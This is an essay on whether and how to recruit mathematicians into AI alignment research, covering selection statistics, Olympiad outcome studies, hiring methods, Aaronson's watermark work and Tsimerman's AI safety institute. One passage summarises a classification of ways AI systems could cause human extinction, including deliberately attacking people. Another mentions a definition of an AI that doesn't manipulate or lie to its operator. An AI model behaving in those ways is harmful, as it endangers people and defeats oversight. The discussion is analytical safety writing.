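The training organiser who was disappointed by recruiting on intellect alone makes the boldest claim about ability. He concluded that high IQ alone correlates little with good work over the long term. He helps run ML4Good, a series of AI safety boot camps. Earlier, he organised a symposium on corrigibility and sought out Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective universities in France. He says the people who succeeded in the long run were motivated, reasoned carefully, were willing to share their work online, and had read Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but were not the top students. ML4Good scores applicants on several qualities.

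This may be sensible advice for someone running a boot camp, but it is weak evidence that ability matters little, because he was comparing people who were nearly all very able. Psychologists call this range restriction, and a calculation shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose that ability and later output have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other, so ability accounts for 25% of the variation in output. Motivation, luck and other factors account for the other 75%. Now suppose that the programme admits only very able people, so that the standard deviation of ability among them is 0.4 times that of all applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, admitting the top 8% would have about this effect.

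| | Variation due to ability | Variation due to everything else | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | 75 | √(25/100) = 0.5 |
| People admitted | 25 × 0.4² = 4 | 75 | √(4/79) ≈ 0.23 |

In general, if the correlation among all applicants is r, and ability varies u times as much among those admitted, the correlation among those admitted is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

An extra point of ability still makes as much difference as before, but the organiser has fewer chances to see that difference and could easily miss it in a small group. With 20 participants and a true correlation of 0.23, the chance that the group will show a correlation of zero or below is about one in six. The organiser would need about 150 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

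Choosing people for several qualities at once makes the problem worse. Suppose ability and motivation are each scored 1, 2 or 3, all nine combinations are equally common, and a person's output is the sum of the two scores. Among applicants, each extra point of ability adds one point of output on average. But if the camp admits only people with a total of at least 5, those with an ability of 2 all have a motivation of 3 and produce 5, while those with an ability of 3 produce 5.5 on average. An extra point of ability now appears to add only half a point of output, because the less able people who got in are more motivated on average.

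"Success" also partly means staying in the field. The best students at famous universities can go into finance, mathematics or AI companies instead, so motivation will predict who is still doing alignment research five years later, even if it has little effect on the quality of their research.

The organiser may still be right. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5, and he would have seen something very similar if the true correlation were 0.1. His advice could be right in both cases, because once all the candidates are very able, a programme will probably gain more by choosing the most motivated than by choosing the most able. But that isn't a reason to expect a motivated person of average ability to do as well as a motivated mathematician.

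### What Olympiad scores predict

The best evidence on mathematical talent comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which teenagers from over a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers in mathematics of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

Agarwal and Gaule found that higher scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) went with more achievement on every measure they tried. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one standard deviation, or 11 points, corresponds to roughly a third more publications. Points on the hardest problems predicted more achievement than points on the easy ones. Among people with a mathematics doctorate, IMO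 gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten mathematics departments.

Agarwal and Gaule found the connection even though all the participants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, a range restriction that might have hidden it. They had two advantages that the boot-camp organiser lacked. The problems are hard enough to spread these students' scores across almost the whole range from 0 to 42, and the study compared thousands of people.

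Part of the connection exists because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Each extra point scored went with a rise of one percentage point in the share who earned a mathematics doctorate, and people who leave the subject seldom publish in it. Participants from poor countries also produced 34% fewer publications than those from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research includes forming concepts and hypotheses, while an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find within hours.

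For alignment, it matters most whether such talent is useful outside mathematics. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) partly answer this by matching the winners of 126 major prizes in science, mathematics and engineering with former contestants in five school Olympiads. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university on their list.

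Most of the IMO participants' prizes were for mathematics, but 11, or about one in eight, were for other subjects. That is more than former contestants in the informatics Olympiad (10) or the physics Olympiad (9) won in all subjects combined. So the talent that the IMO detects seems to be useful elsewhere, at least to people who choose to leave mathematics.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of recruiting young mathematicians, but it comes from subjects whose experts broadly agree about what deserves a prize. The IMO tests whether someone can solve a well-posed problem, and that skill may predict success only in fields where other people have already posed the problems. Nobody has checked whether IMO scores predict who will come up with good definitions, in alignment or in mathematics. Only one in 56 gold medallists won a major prize, so even a very strong predictor leaves a recruiter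 quite uncertain about any one person.

### What happens to people who change fields

A mathematician who moves into alignment brings some advantages but gives up others. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their previous work. They found that the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had, which they called the "pivot penalty". This was true even when researchers moved to meet a sudden need, such as during the COVID-19 pandemic. One explanation is that researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts are in their old field.

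In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined all 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts, so a move from biology to cell and molecular biology counted as shorter than one from physics to sociology.

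The university admitted 15.0% of all applicants. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.3% of the overall admission rate. This is about the same as the effect of a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average on the American four-point scale. Among those who enrolled, people who had changed fields also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than that of similar students who had stayed in their subject.

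But students who changed fields published about as much as those who didn't, and other researchers cited them about as often. They were also no more likely to be among the most successful fifth of their year, so Xiang and colleagues found no sign that changing fields is a risk that occasionally leads to great success.

The studies are consistent with recruiting mathematics students rather than professors into alignment, but they don't compare the two age groups fairly. Hill and colleagues measured the impact of individual papers, while Xiang and colleagues measured progress through a degree. Also, only admitted students had any publications in the new field to count, and the admissions committee may have rejected those who would have struggled most.

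Newcomers to an established field must learn its literature before they can contribute, and critics will notice if they haven't. A pre-paradigmatic field has less agreed knowledge to learn, so the penalty for moving into one might be smaller. But it also has no standard course to help newcomers catch up, and yams and colleagues found that conceptual researchers need years of discussion with others in the field, so the penalty might instead be larger. We can't tell from these studies which effect is stronger.

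Xiang and colleagues also distinguish between the harm to a person's career and the benefit to the field. Physicists who moved into biology helped to found molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists understand decisions. A few such people could justify recruiting many mathematicians, even if most would have had better careers in mathematics.

A recommendation from someone already in the new field may help. Xiang and colleagues estimated that it removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, although this result wasn't statistically significant on their main measure. The estimate is consistent with what employers told Teichman about references. A mathematician who wants to be taken seriously in alignment might therefore do well to start with a joint project with someone already in the field.

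### Which hiring methods work?

Psychologists have studied for a century how well employers can predict who will be good at a job, and for decades the standard view was that a test of general mental ability was among the best methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence again in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that hiring methods are useful, but considerably less so than people had thought.

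Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often corrected too much for range restriction. A company can measure performance only among the people it employs, and their test scores usually vary less than the applicants' did. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers used to adjust it upwards, reversing the boot-camp calculation. But in many studies, the company gave the test to existing employees it had hired in some other way. Their scores varied about as much as applicants' scores, so there was little to correct.

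In the revised estimates, the correlation between mental ability and job performance is 0.31, down from 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers mark the answers on a scale fixed in advance, have the highest correlation, at 0.42. Work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the actual job, are at 0.33. SIOP's article for the profession, *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, suggests that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor.

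A correlation of 0.42 means that, of two random candidates, the one who did better in the interview will turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the mental ability test, with a correlation of 0.31, the figure is 60%. So the best method isn't much better than a mental ability test, and neither is very reliable.

Some psychologists still dispute the revision. They think Sackett and colleagues dropped too many of the corrections, and they object that the new figure for mental ability doesn't account for job complexity. The second objection is relevant here because research is more complex than most jobs, so mental ability may matter more in it.

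The work on range restriction is also a reason not to make too much of the boot-camp calculation. Someone who believes in talent could guess that ability varied 0.4 times as much among the organiser's participants and "correct" his low correlation upwards. Doing this without knowing how much the participants really varied would be the mistake that Sackett and colleagues describe.

Employers in alignment can copy some of these methods. The ten-hour research task at MATS is a work sample, and a good one for an Iterator, whose job consists largely of such tasks. A work sample for a Connector would be much harder to design. Nobody can find a good definition of "agent" in ten hours, and a candidate who found a promising one might not convince the examiner. Structured interviews have a similar difficulty, because whoever writes the marking scale has to know what a good answer looks like, and Wentworth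 and Aschenbrenner would probably write very different scales for the same job.

The hiring studies also had a measure of success to predict, usually a rating by the employee's manager. A manager in a warehouse or a bank can see fairly soon whether the work is getting done, but a research lead usually can't with an alignment theorist.

### A score for useful alignment research

There is no agreed measure of how useful alignment research is, so nobody can calculate how well mathematical talent, programming speed or anything else predicts its usefulness. Kidd mentions several proxies that MATS can observe, including the jobs its alumni get, the organisations they found, citations of their papers, and whether companies or governments adopt their ideas. Each is informative, but people can do well on all of them by working on fashionable topics.

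Kidd has also suggested asking expert advisers to compare papers two at a time and turning their choices into ratings, as chess federations do with game results. MATS has collected some advisers' favourite papers but hasn't built a full rating system. A full system would be well worth trying, because comparing two papers is easier than giving each a mark out of ten, and MATS already has advisers and several years of alumni papers. MATS could then check whether the applicants with the best test results went on to write the papers that the advisers preferred.

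Advisers' ratings might be too noisy to show how well test scores predict usefulness. Suppose test scores have a true correlation of 0.5 with usefulness, but two advisers' ratings of the same papers correlate at only 0.25. If the advisers' errors are random, test scores will correlate with a single adviser's ratings at about 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25, even before any range restriction. Averaging the ratings of many advisers would remove most of this noise.

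Averaging advisers' judgments can't resolve a disagreement about what the field is for. If half the advisers always prefer a paper on debate to its rivals and the other half never do, it wins half of its comparisons and gets the same rating as a paper that every adviser finds exactly average. MATS could publish separate ratings for each group of advisers, which would at least show whether different skills predict success by different standards.

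Opinions of research also change over time. Turner thought highly of his power-seeking theorems while he was proving them, but a few years later he regretted the definitions behind them. Advisers who rated that work in 2021 and again in 2024 might have reached different conclusions about whether a talent for proof had produced something useful. The advisers would have to record their ratings now, along with the applicants' test results, and rate the work again after five or ten years, when they may know more about which papers helped anyone make an AI safer.

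## Can leading mathematicians be recruited, and what has happened when they were?

Fields medallists rarely apply to training programmes, so somebody has to ask them. In 2021 and 2022, forum users argued about whether asking would help. Since then, two prominent theorists have decided to work on AI safety.

### Can money change what a mathematician works on?

In a comment that P. quoted above the draft letter to Terence Tao, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he turned up wanting to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about hiring Tao, his advisers said that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. Yudkowsky added that experience with university professors had already confirmed this.

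A reader with a background in mathematics thought this was partly wrong, because hedge funds hire talented mathematicians all the time. For example, Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem (how densely equal balls can fit together) in 24 dimensions, had left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei had also recruited four Fields medallists, including Laurent Lafforgue. The reader wasn't sure whether the medallists were doing applied work, or how much the money had mattered to any one person.

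These examples contradict the advisers less than they seem to. A hedge fund can approach hundreds of able people and needs only a few who are willing, while the advisers were talking about one man and others like him. Lafforgue already loved toposes, which Grothendieck invented, and has gone on studying them at Huawei. The company may simply have paid him to do what interested him anyway.

Another forum participant thought recruiters should instead offer permanent jobs, which nearly all brilliant mathematicians want before they are 35. Those who cared most about money, the participant argued, would already be in finance. France pays its researchers badly but is still strong in mathematics, which the participant attributed to its secure posts. The participant suggested hiring many doctoral students, promising 80% of them a research post of three to five years afterwards, and giving 80% of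 those people tenure, so that about 64 of every 100 students would end up with a permanent job. This would be expensive, but it might attract people who would never respond to an emailed appeal to save the world.

The most expensive idea in P.'s thread was to offer $100 million to anyone who solved alignment and to pay 100 top researchers $1 million each to try for a year. Even if they all failed, some might become interested and keep working on the problem. The salaries would be easy to pay, but the prize would need judges who could recognise a solution, and the field doesn't agree on what would count as one.

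### The letter to Tao

The draft letter told Tao that the leaders of two AI organisations wanted him. They were Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had said on a podcast that he would like Tao on a team he planned to assemble when human-level AI was near, though he hadn't told Tao the full plan. The letter said the problem was extremely urgent and would deeply affect Tao's family, and recommended an introductory course. P. thought sending it had almost no downside, and gave readers until 23 June 2022 to object.

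Several readers criticised the letter. The most detailed critic found it pushy and thought it would do mild harm if Tao read it. The critic argued that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was important, and that mentioning two leaders implied that he should take orders from them. The critic also thought the letter showed little respect for curiosity, which is how Tao chooses his work, and would have sent him the kind of technical arguments that researchers use with each other. Another reader asked P. to imagine what a stranger's letter about deflecting meteorites would have to say to get a reply.

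Others worried that if Tao first heard about alignment from a badly written email, he might be less willing to listen to a colleague who raised it later, and that other mathematicians might hear about the email too. Cranks already comment regularly on Tao's blog to tell him that he is wasting his time, and he sensibly ignores them. One commenter feared that if a forum encouraged this kind of approach, people might move from emails to phone calls and unannounced office visits.

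Most of the constructive suggestions were about finding someone better suited to approach mathematicians. Academics who already took the risks seriously could speak to their own colleagues, and would know how to describe the problem in a way that interested them. One reader who works with random matrices, which Tao has written a book about, said that anyone who wanted Tao's help should bring him a properly stated mathematical problem. Another expected more from young people who had done impressive technical work but were much less busy and less famous.

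P. then heard that someone with a much better chance would soon contact Tao, and turned to Hassabis instead, hoping to persuade him to assemble his team at once. A reader also proposed Maxim Kontsevich, a Fields medallist who had said on a panel in 2014 that AI might match human mathematicians within our lifetimes, and that working on it might be immoral. Somebody asked much later what had come of this, and nobody reported an answer from Tao.

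### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Earlier in 2022, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had written on his blog that he would provisionally be willing to take a year's leave from the University of Texas and work on alignment full-time for $500,000. The reader who had mentioned hedge funds thought Aaronson was a much better prospect than Tao because he had already shown interest, knew the arguments, and wouldn't find the people strange. The reader wanted funders to make Aaronson a formal offer and arrange a conversation with his former student Paul Christiano. While P.'s thread was still active, Aaronson announced that he was going to OpenAI for a year.

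Aaronson's task was to find out what complexity theory could contribute to AI safety. In his announcement, he admitted that he didn't know whether it could contribute anything and said he had a year to find out. In a lecture that November, he said that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to correct people's mistakes. He had long felt that AI safety had neither, but researchers could now at least experiment on language models. Yudkowsky's warning about feedback therefore applied less to Aaronson, who had waited until some feedback was available.

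His best-known project was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that shows that a text came from a particular company's model. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability p, and the computer normally picks a word at random according to these probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few words together determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The computer then picks the word with the highest value of

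r^(1/p)

Suppose the text so far is "The sky was", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" a probability of 0.1. Here are two possible cases:

| r for "blue" | r for "grey" | Score for "blue" | Score for "grey" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.35 | blue |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.90 | grey |

"Grey" is chosen only if its r is very high. If the values of r are random, this happens exactly one time in ten, so the watermark doesn't make the writing any worse.

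Anyone with the key can work out r for every word in a suspicious essay. The average will be close to 1/2 if a person wrote it and higher if the model did, because the model is more likely to choose words with a high r. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word's r is the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. If this happened at every one of 200 words, the average would be about eight standard deviations above the average expected from a human author. But if only one word is possible, the key makes no difference, so very predictable text carries hardly any watermark. Aaronson's own test adds up a slightly different function of r, but works on the same principle.

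His colleague Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, but OpenAI didn't release it. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that people at the company had argued about it for two years. According to the newspaper, the method was 99.9% effective when there was enough text, but nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a company survey said that a watermark would put them off if rivals didn't have one. OpenAI said publicly that people could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. It also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Google put a related scheme into its Gemini models that year.

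Aaronson had therefore solved a practical problem with some short and rather beautiful mathematics, and OpenAI's reasons for not using it had little to do with the quality of his work. But a watermark mainly helps against misuse, such as a student handing in an essay ChatGPT wrote, and does little for alignment. The training organiser who criticised Aaronson's work at OpenAI was too harsh about the result but right about where it came from, since numbers that look random to everyone without a key are a standard tool of cryptography and complexity theory.

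Aaronson has been modest about the rest of his work there. He has described conversations in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was pleased with the watermark but wanted a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it but had little progress to report. He returned to Texas in 2024 after two years. The watermarking problem could be stated in a sentence and a solution tested within months, but Sutskever's question required choosing a definition first, and nobody else has found one either.

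### Jacob Tsimerman changes subject

By 2025, mathematical institutes had begun to organise work on AI safety. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, many mathematicians wanted to contribute to the subject, and the institute ran a programme on it from 3 November to 12 December. The Fields Institute in Toronto advertised two-year posts for recent doctoral graduates to work on the mathematics of understanding neural networks, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. These programmes were for people already curious about the subject, and none attracted the publicity that followed in July 2026.

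Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, doubted for most of his career that AI would get very far. He changed his mind in 2022 after trying ChatGPT, according to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew translation of a *Wall Street Journal* profile. He reasoned that if it could talk about chocolate and write a poem, it could probably learn to do mathematics. Unsure what would become of mathematics, he stopped taking on graduate students whose work had nothing to do with AI. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch published a classification of the ways AI could lead to the death of everyone on Earth. In some, AI systems attack people deliberately. In others, AI systems are indifferent to people and crowd out things they need, such as food production, and in others still, countries use AI to fight wars of unprecedented destructiveness.

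On 23 July 2026, Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia, mainly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links geometry with number theory. He then told journalists that he was about to start work at OpenAI. Of the other three new medallists, one planned to continue working on partial differential equations, one wanted to try out AI, and one did not yet know what to do next. Tsimerman also told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he would use his new fame to direct as many people as he could into AI safety.

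Jacob Tsimerman decided to join OpenAI because he considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place to work on it was inside a company that builds the models, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Money had little to do with the decision, and the timing suited him because his last doctoral students were about to finish. In an interview with *New Scientist*, retold in Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he complained that safety work today more or less consists of asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it behaves well enough for long enough. He wanted stricter tests under controlled conditions, in which a model can't take certain actions until some other condition holds, though he admitted that this is much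 easier said than done. He also wanted government and international bodies to examine every model before its release, using tests that experts debate in public and keep up to date.

Tsimerman's case fits what Yudkowsky's advisers had said. He had been worrying about AI for several years before he accepted a job at a leading AI company, so the enormous salaries these companies can offer weren't what first interested him. His case also suggests that a recruiter could do better by looking for mathematicians who are already worried about AI than by working down a list of prizewinners, since only one of the four medallists chose AI safety.

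The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni joked that hiring Tsimerman was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", implying that the job would not use his gift. That would be a fair criticism if Tsimerman's gift were only for number theory. But mathematicians admire him for carrying ideas between distant subjects, especially for using o-minimality, a concept from logic, to solve problems in algebraic geometry. Someone who can do that may also recognise when a mathematical idea fits a problem in AI. The criticism also depends on mathematicians' current work continuing, and Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at nearly everything they now do.

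### An institute for visiting mathematicians

In September 2026 Tsimerman announced that he and Critch were founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), an independent non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, with Tsimerman as scientific director. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he did this instead of taking the job at OpenAI, although he said the institute would work with OpenAI and other companies. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, so it isn't clear whether he ever started the job.

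MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people who build the most advanced models. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. Jackson reports that it is also open to theorists from computer science, physics and other fields. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million, and the institute is looking for more donors. At the rate Aaronson named in 2022, thirty people would cost $7.5 million for half a year, so unless the visitors accept less, the initial funding would cover only one semester of that size.

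MAISI's stated aim is to develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying the risks of AI and to encourage ways of reducing them. Tsimerman describes a goal closer to interpretability in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He wants to know how to tell from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Newcomers will first study existing safety research. When speed matters, researchers will publish lecture notes or blog posts without waiting for peer review. Tsimerman says they don't care about credit and would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before the institute opened.

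Skipping peer review will probably do little harm, since colleagues or computers can check the proofs, and referees might not know whether a theorem matters for safety. The people the visitors talk to will therefore matter a lot. If people who train models attend the seminars, a mathematician whose assumptions don't fit any real network may find out in an afternoon.

A semester is long enough for a good mathematician to make progress on a well-stated problem, such as one from Levine's collection. It's short for learning to choose problems, which employers interviewed by MATS thought takes years. But it could serve as the sort of trial period that forum users argued about in 2021. The visitors can find out whether they like the work without giving up their professorships, and the institute will see what thirty of them can do, whereas earlier arguments had only one or two famous examples to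 draw on.

Tsimerman argues that mathematicians suit the problem because they are "extremely comfortable" building things when they don't yet know the answers. This is true of anyone who has spent years on an open conjecture, although a conjecture at least makes clear what would count as an answer. In November, Tsimerman (2026) wrote for a general audience, in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, that mathematics is critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of the theory behind a technology. Most of his critics would agree, but they doubt that such a theory will arrive in time or that developers could use it to decide what to do.

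### Mathematicians who join the companies

Many more mathematicians may be moving to AI companies without thinking about safety. The academic mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says that senior researchers, including people who have run research groups for decades, are leaving for the leading companies, and that some are going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes" (x-risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The poster gives no figures, so this is one insider's impression. But mathematicians have understandable reasons to go, because AI systems are now proving research-level theorems and many academics fear that their life's work no longer matters. A mathematician whom Tsimerman once supervised already works at Anthropic, and in July reported that one of its models had disproved an 87-year-old conjecture.

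The poster regards recruiting mathematicians to alignment as a stretch goal. The poster thinks it would be much easier to persuade a good number of them not to join AI companies, with the simple message that nobody is ready for superintelligence, so they shouldn't help anyone build it faster. Another participant went further and argued that mathematics has mostly made things worse so far, by helping companies build more capable AI with almost no regard for whether anyone can control it. On this view, ten mathematicians who stay away from the companies could do more good than ten who join MAISI and prove theorems nobody uses.

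The argument depends partly on whether a company can replace the people who refuse to work there. If the next candidate is 90% as good, the company loses only a tenth of what a mathematician who turns down the job would have contributed. The loss is larger when the person is hard to replace, and the poster is mainly worried about some of the best mathematicians in the world. The argument also depends on the danger. One participant pointed out that joining a company makes more sense if the main risk is that criminals or governments will misuse AI, since an employee can help build safeguards against that, than if the main risk is that nobody will be able to control the systems.

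Persuading people has been slow. In private conversations, the poster has convinced about 20 colleagues and students that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. This seems to work because they already trust the poster. Even so, the poster sometimes has to be quite forceful to keep them from drifting to more comfortable subjects. Recommending a book rarely helps. The poster has considered approaching ten times as many people, including distant acquaintances, but expects this to be harder, riskier and less effective. Someone replied that people find it hard to act on advice about what not to do, and hard to admit that a problem is real when they have no way to work on it. If so, an institute that offers mathematicians something useful to do may also be one of the better ways to keep them from speeding up AI.

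Tsimerman has encouraged people to move into AI safety. In July he also wrote that he was happy to see an open letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. The poster considered him the obvious person to warn mathematicians publicly, but wished he had been more forceful.

Some participants in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* didn't want mathematicians to take up alignment at all. One thought that nobody was anywhere near knowing how to align a superintelligence, that the people in the field seemed unable to make progress, and that mathematicians should therefore work on stopping anyone from building one and on ways to make humans more intelligent. Another worried that newcomers would bring technical skill but poor judgement about strategy. The poster answered that most institutions cope with this by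 letting a few people with good judgement direct many people with technical skill. The participant who had raised the worry didn't think the field had people with good enough judgement to do this.

The companies are also paying for mathematicians who stay in universities. In October 2026, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI together committed $15 million in money and resources, one and a half times MAISI's first grant, to help the profession adapt to AI. It will fund workshops and other projects in which mathematicians assess results produced with AI, learn to use the new tools, and agree on standards for using them. David Spergel, the foundation's president, said that mathematicians should lead these discussions rather than any single company. The foundation will invite proposals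 from anyone, so a mathematician who wants colleagues to hear about the risks before they take a job could apply.

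## Does AI that proves theorems make mathematicians less useful for alignment?

Soon after the leading AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, that the hardest problems the models could solve were about as hard as those a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. He said they had not really succeeded at problems that needed creativity. His assessment was soon out of date. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers thinks that AI systems rose during 2026 from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

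Mathematicians are best known for proving things, but AI that proves theorems would make them unnecessary for alignment only if alignment needed them for their proofs.

### What AI systems can now prove

Companies turned to unsolved problems partly because solved ones had become too easy for their models. Litt's interviewers guessed that models would master FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, by the end of the following year. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it published a controversial solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

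On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript gives a new method of multiplying large matrices, in which doubling their width multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of a little over five. Nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster.

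Some of the October results are probably wrong. Only about 42% of the main ones came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

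The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper explaining it. Two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

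Other systems have needed less guidance. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that any convex solid can be covered by eight or fewer smaller copies of itself. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) says that the system found the proof with minimal human involvement and that a second system translated it into Lean. Recruiters therefore shouldn't assume that skill at proving theorems will stay scarce.

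### Is any alignment plan waiting for a theorem?

At ILIAD, Yudkowsky asked whether any alignment plan is really waiting for a theorem. The question is more practical now, because a plan's supporters could try giving the problem to an AI. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* gives a sceptical answer, which looks right for most of the plans that mathematicians have worked on.

For example, an AI might prove that an honest debater can win under weaker conditions than theorists now assume, but developers would still need to find out how well people judge real arguments in English. On the shutdown button problem, researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of corrigibility to prove theorems about. Levine's question about how long two FairBots must search before they cooperate calls for a theorem, but it isn't clear that any developer's safety plan depends on the answer.

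ARC comes closest to an exception, because its target for predicting a network's average behaviour is precise enough for a machine to propose methods and test them. But a person or a machine has to invent a method before anyone can prove that it works.

AI that proves theorems reduces mathematicians' usefulness for alignment less than one might expect, because a shortage of proofs wasn't holding alignment back. But it does weaken any argument for recruiting mathematicians that relies mainly on their skill at proving things.

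### Three machines for a theorist

*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, by the head of a small mathematical research lab, imagines three machines and asks how much each would help. The first determines only whether a statement is provable. A theorist could use it to build a theory, for example by checking which definitions have interesting consequences. If she had defined "an AI that doesn't manipulate its operator", she could check whether any system meets the definition, whether every system does, and whether a system that meets it could still lie to the operator. If no system meets it, or every system does, she can discard it at once instead of studying it for months.

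A mathematician would still have to think of the questions. A theorem-proving AI would have saved Soares and colleagues very little time on their one-line proof about disobedient helpers, and they would still have had to come up with the question it answers.

The author doubts that yes-or-no answers to all their current conjectures would speed up their research much, because they get ideas for the next conjectures from the proofs. A machine that supplied those proofs would be substantially more useful. But the author worries about losing practice. They and their research fellows learned to think in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, partly by writing proofs themselves, and might not learn nearly as much by reading a machine's.

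In principle, the first machine could do the second one's job, because "There is a proof of this theorem that begins with the symbol A" is itself a mathematical statement. A theorist could ask the first machine about each possible first symbol, then each possible second symbol, and so on until she had a complete proof. But the proof might be millions of lines long, and she might learn nothing from it. So the important difference between the machines, for a theorist, is how much a person can learn from their output.

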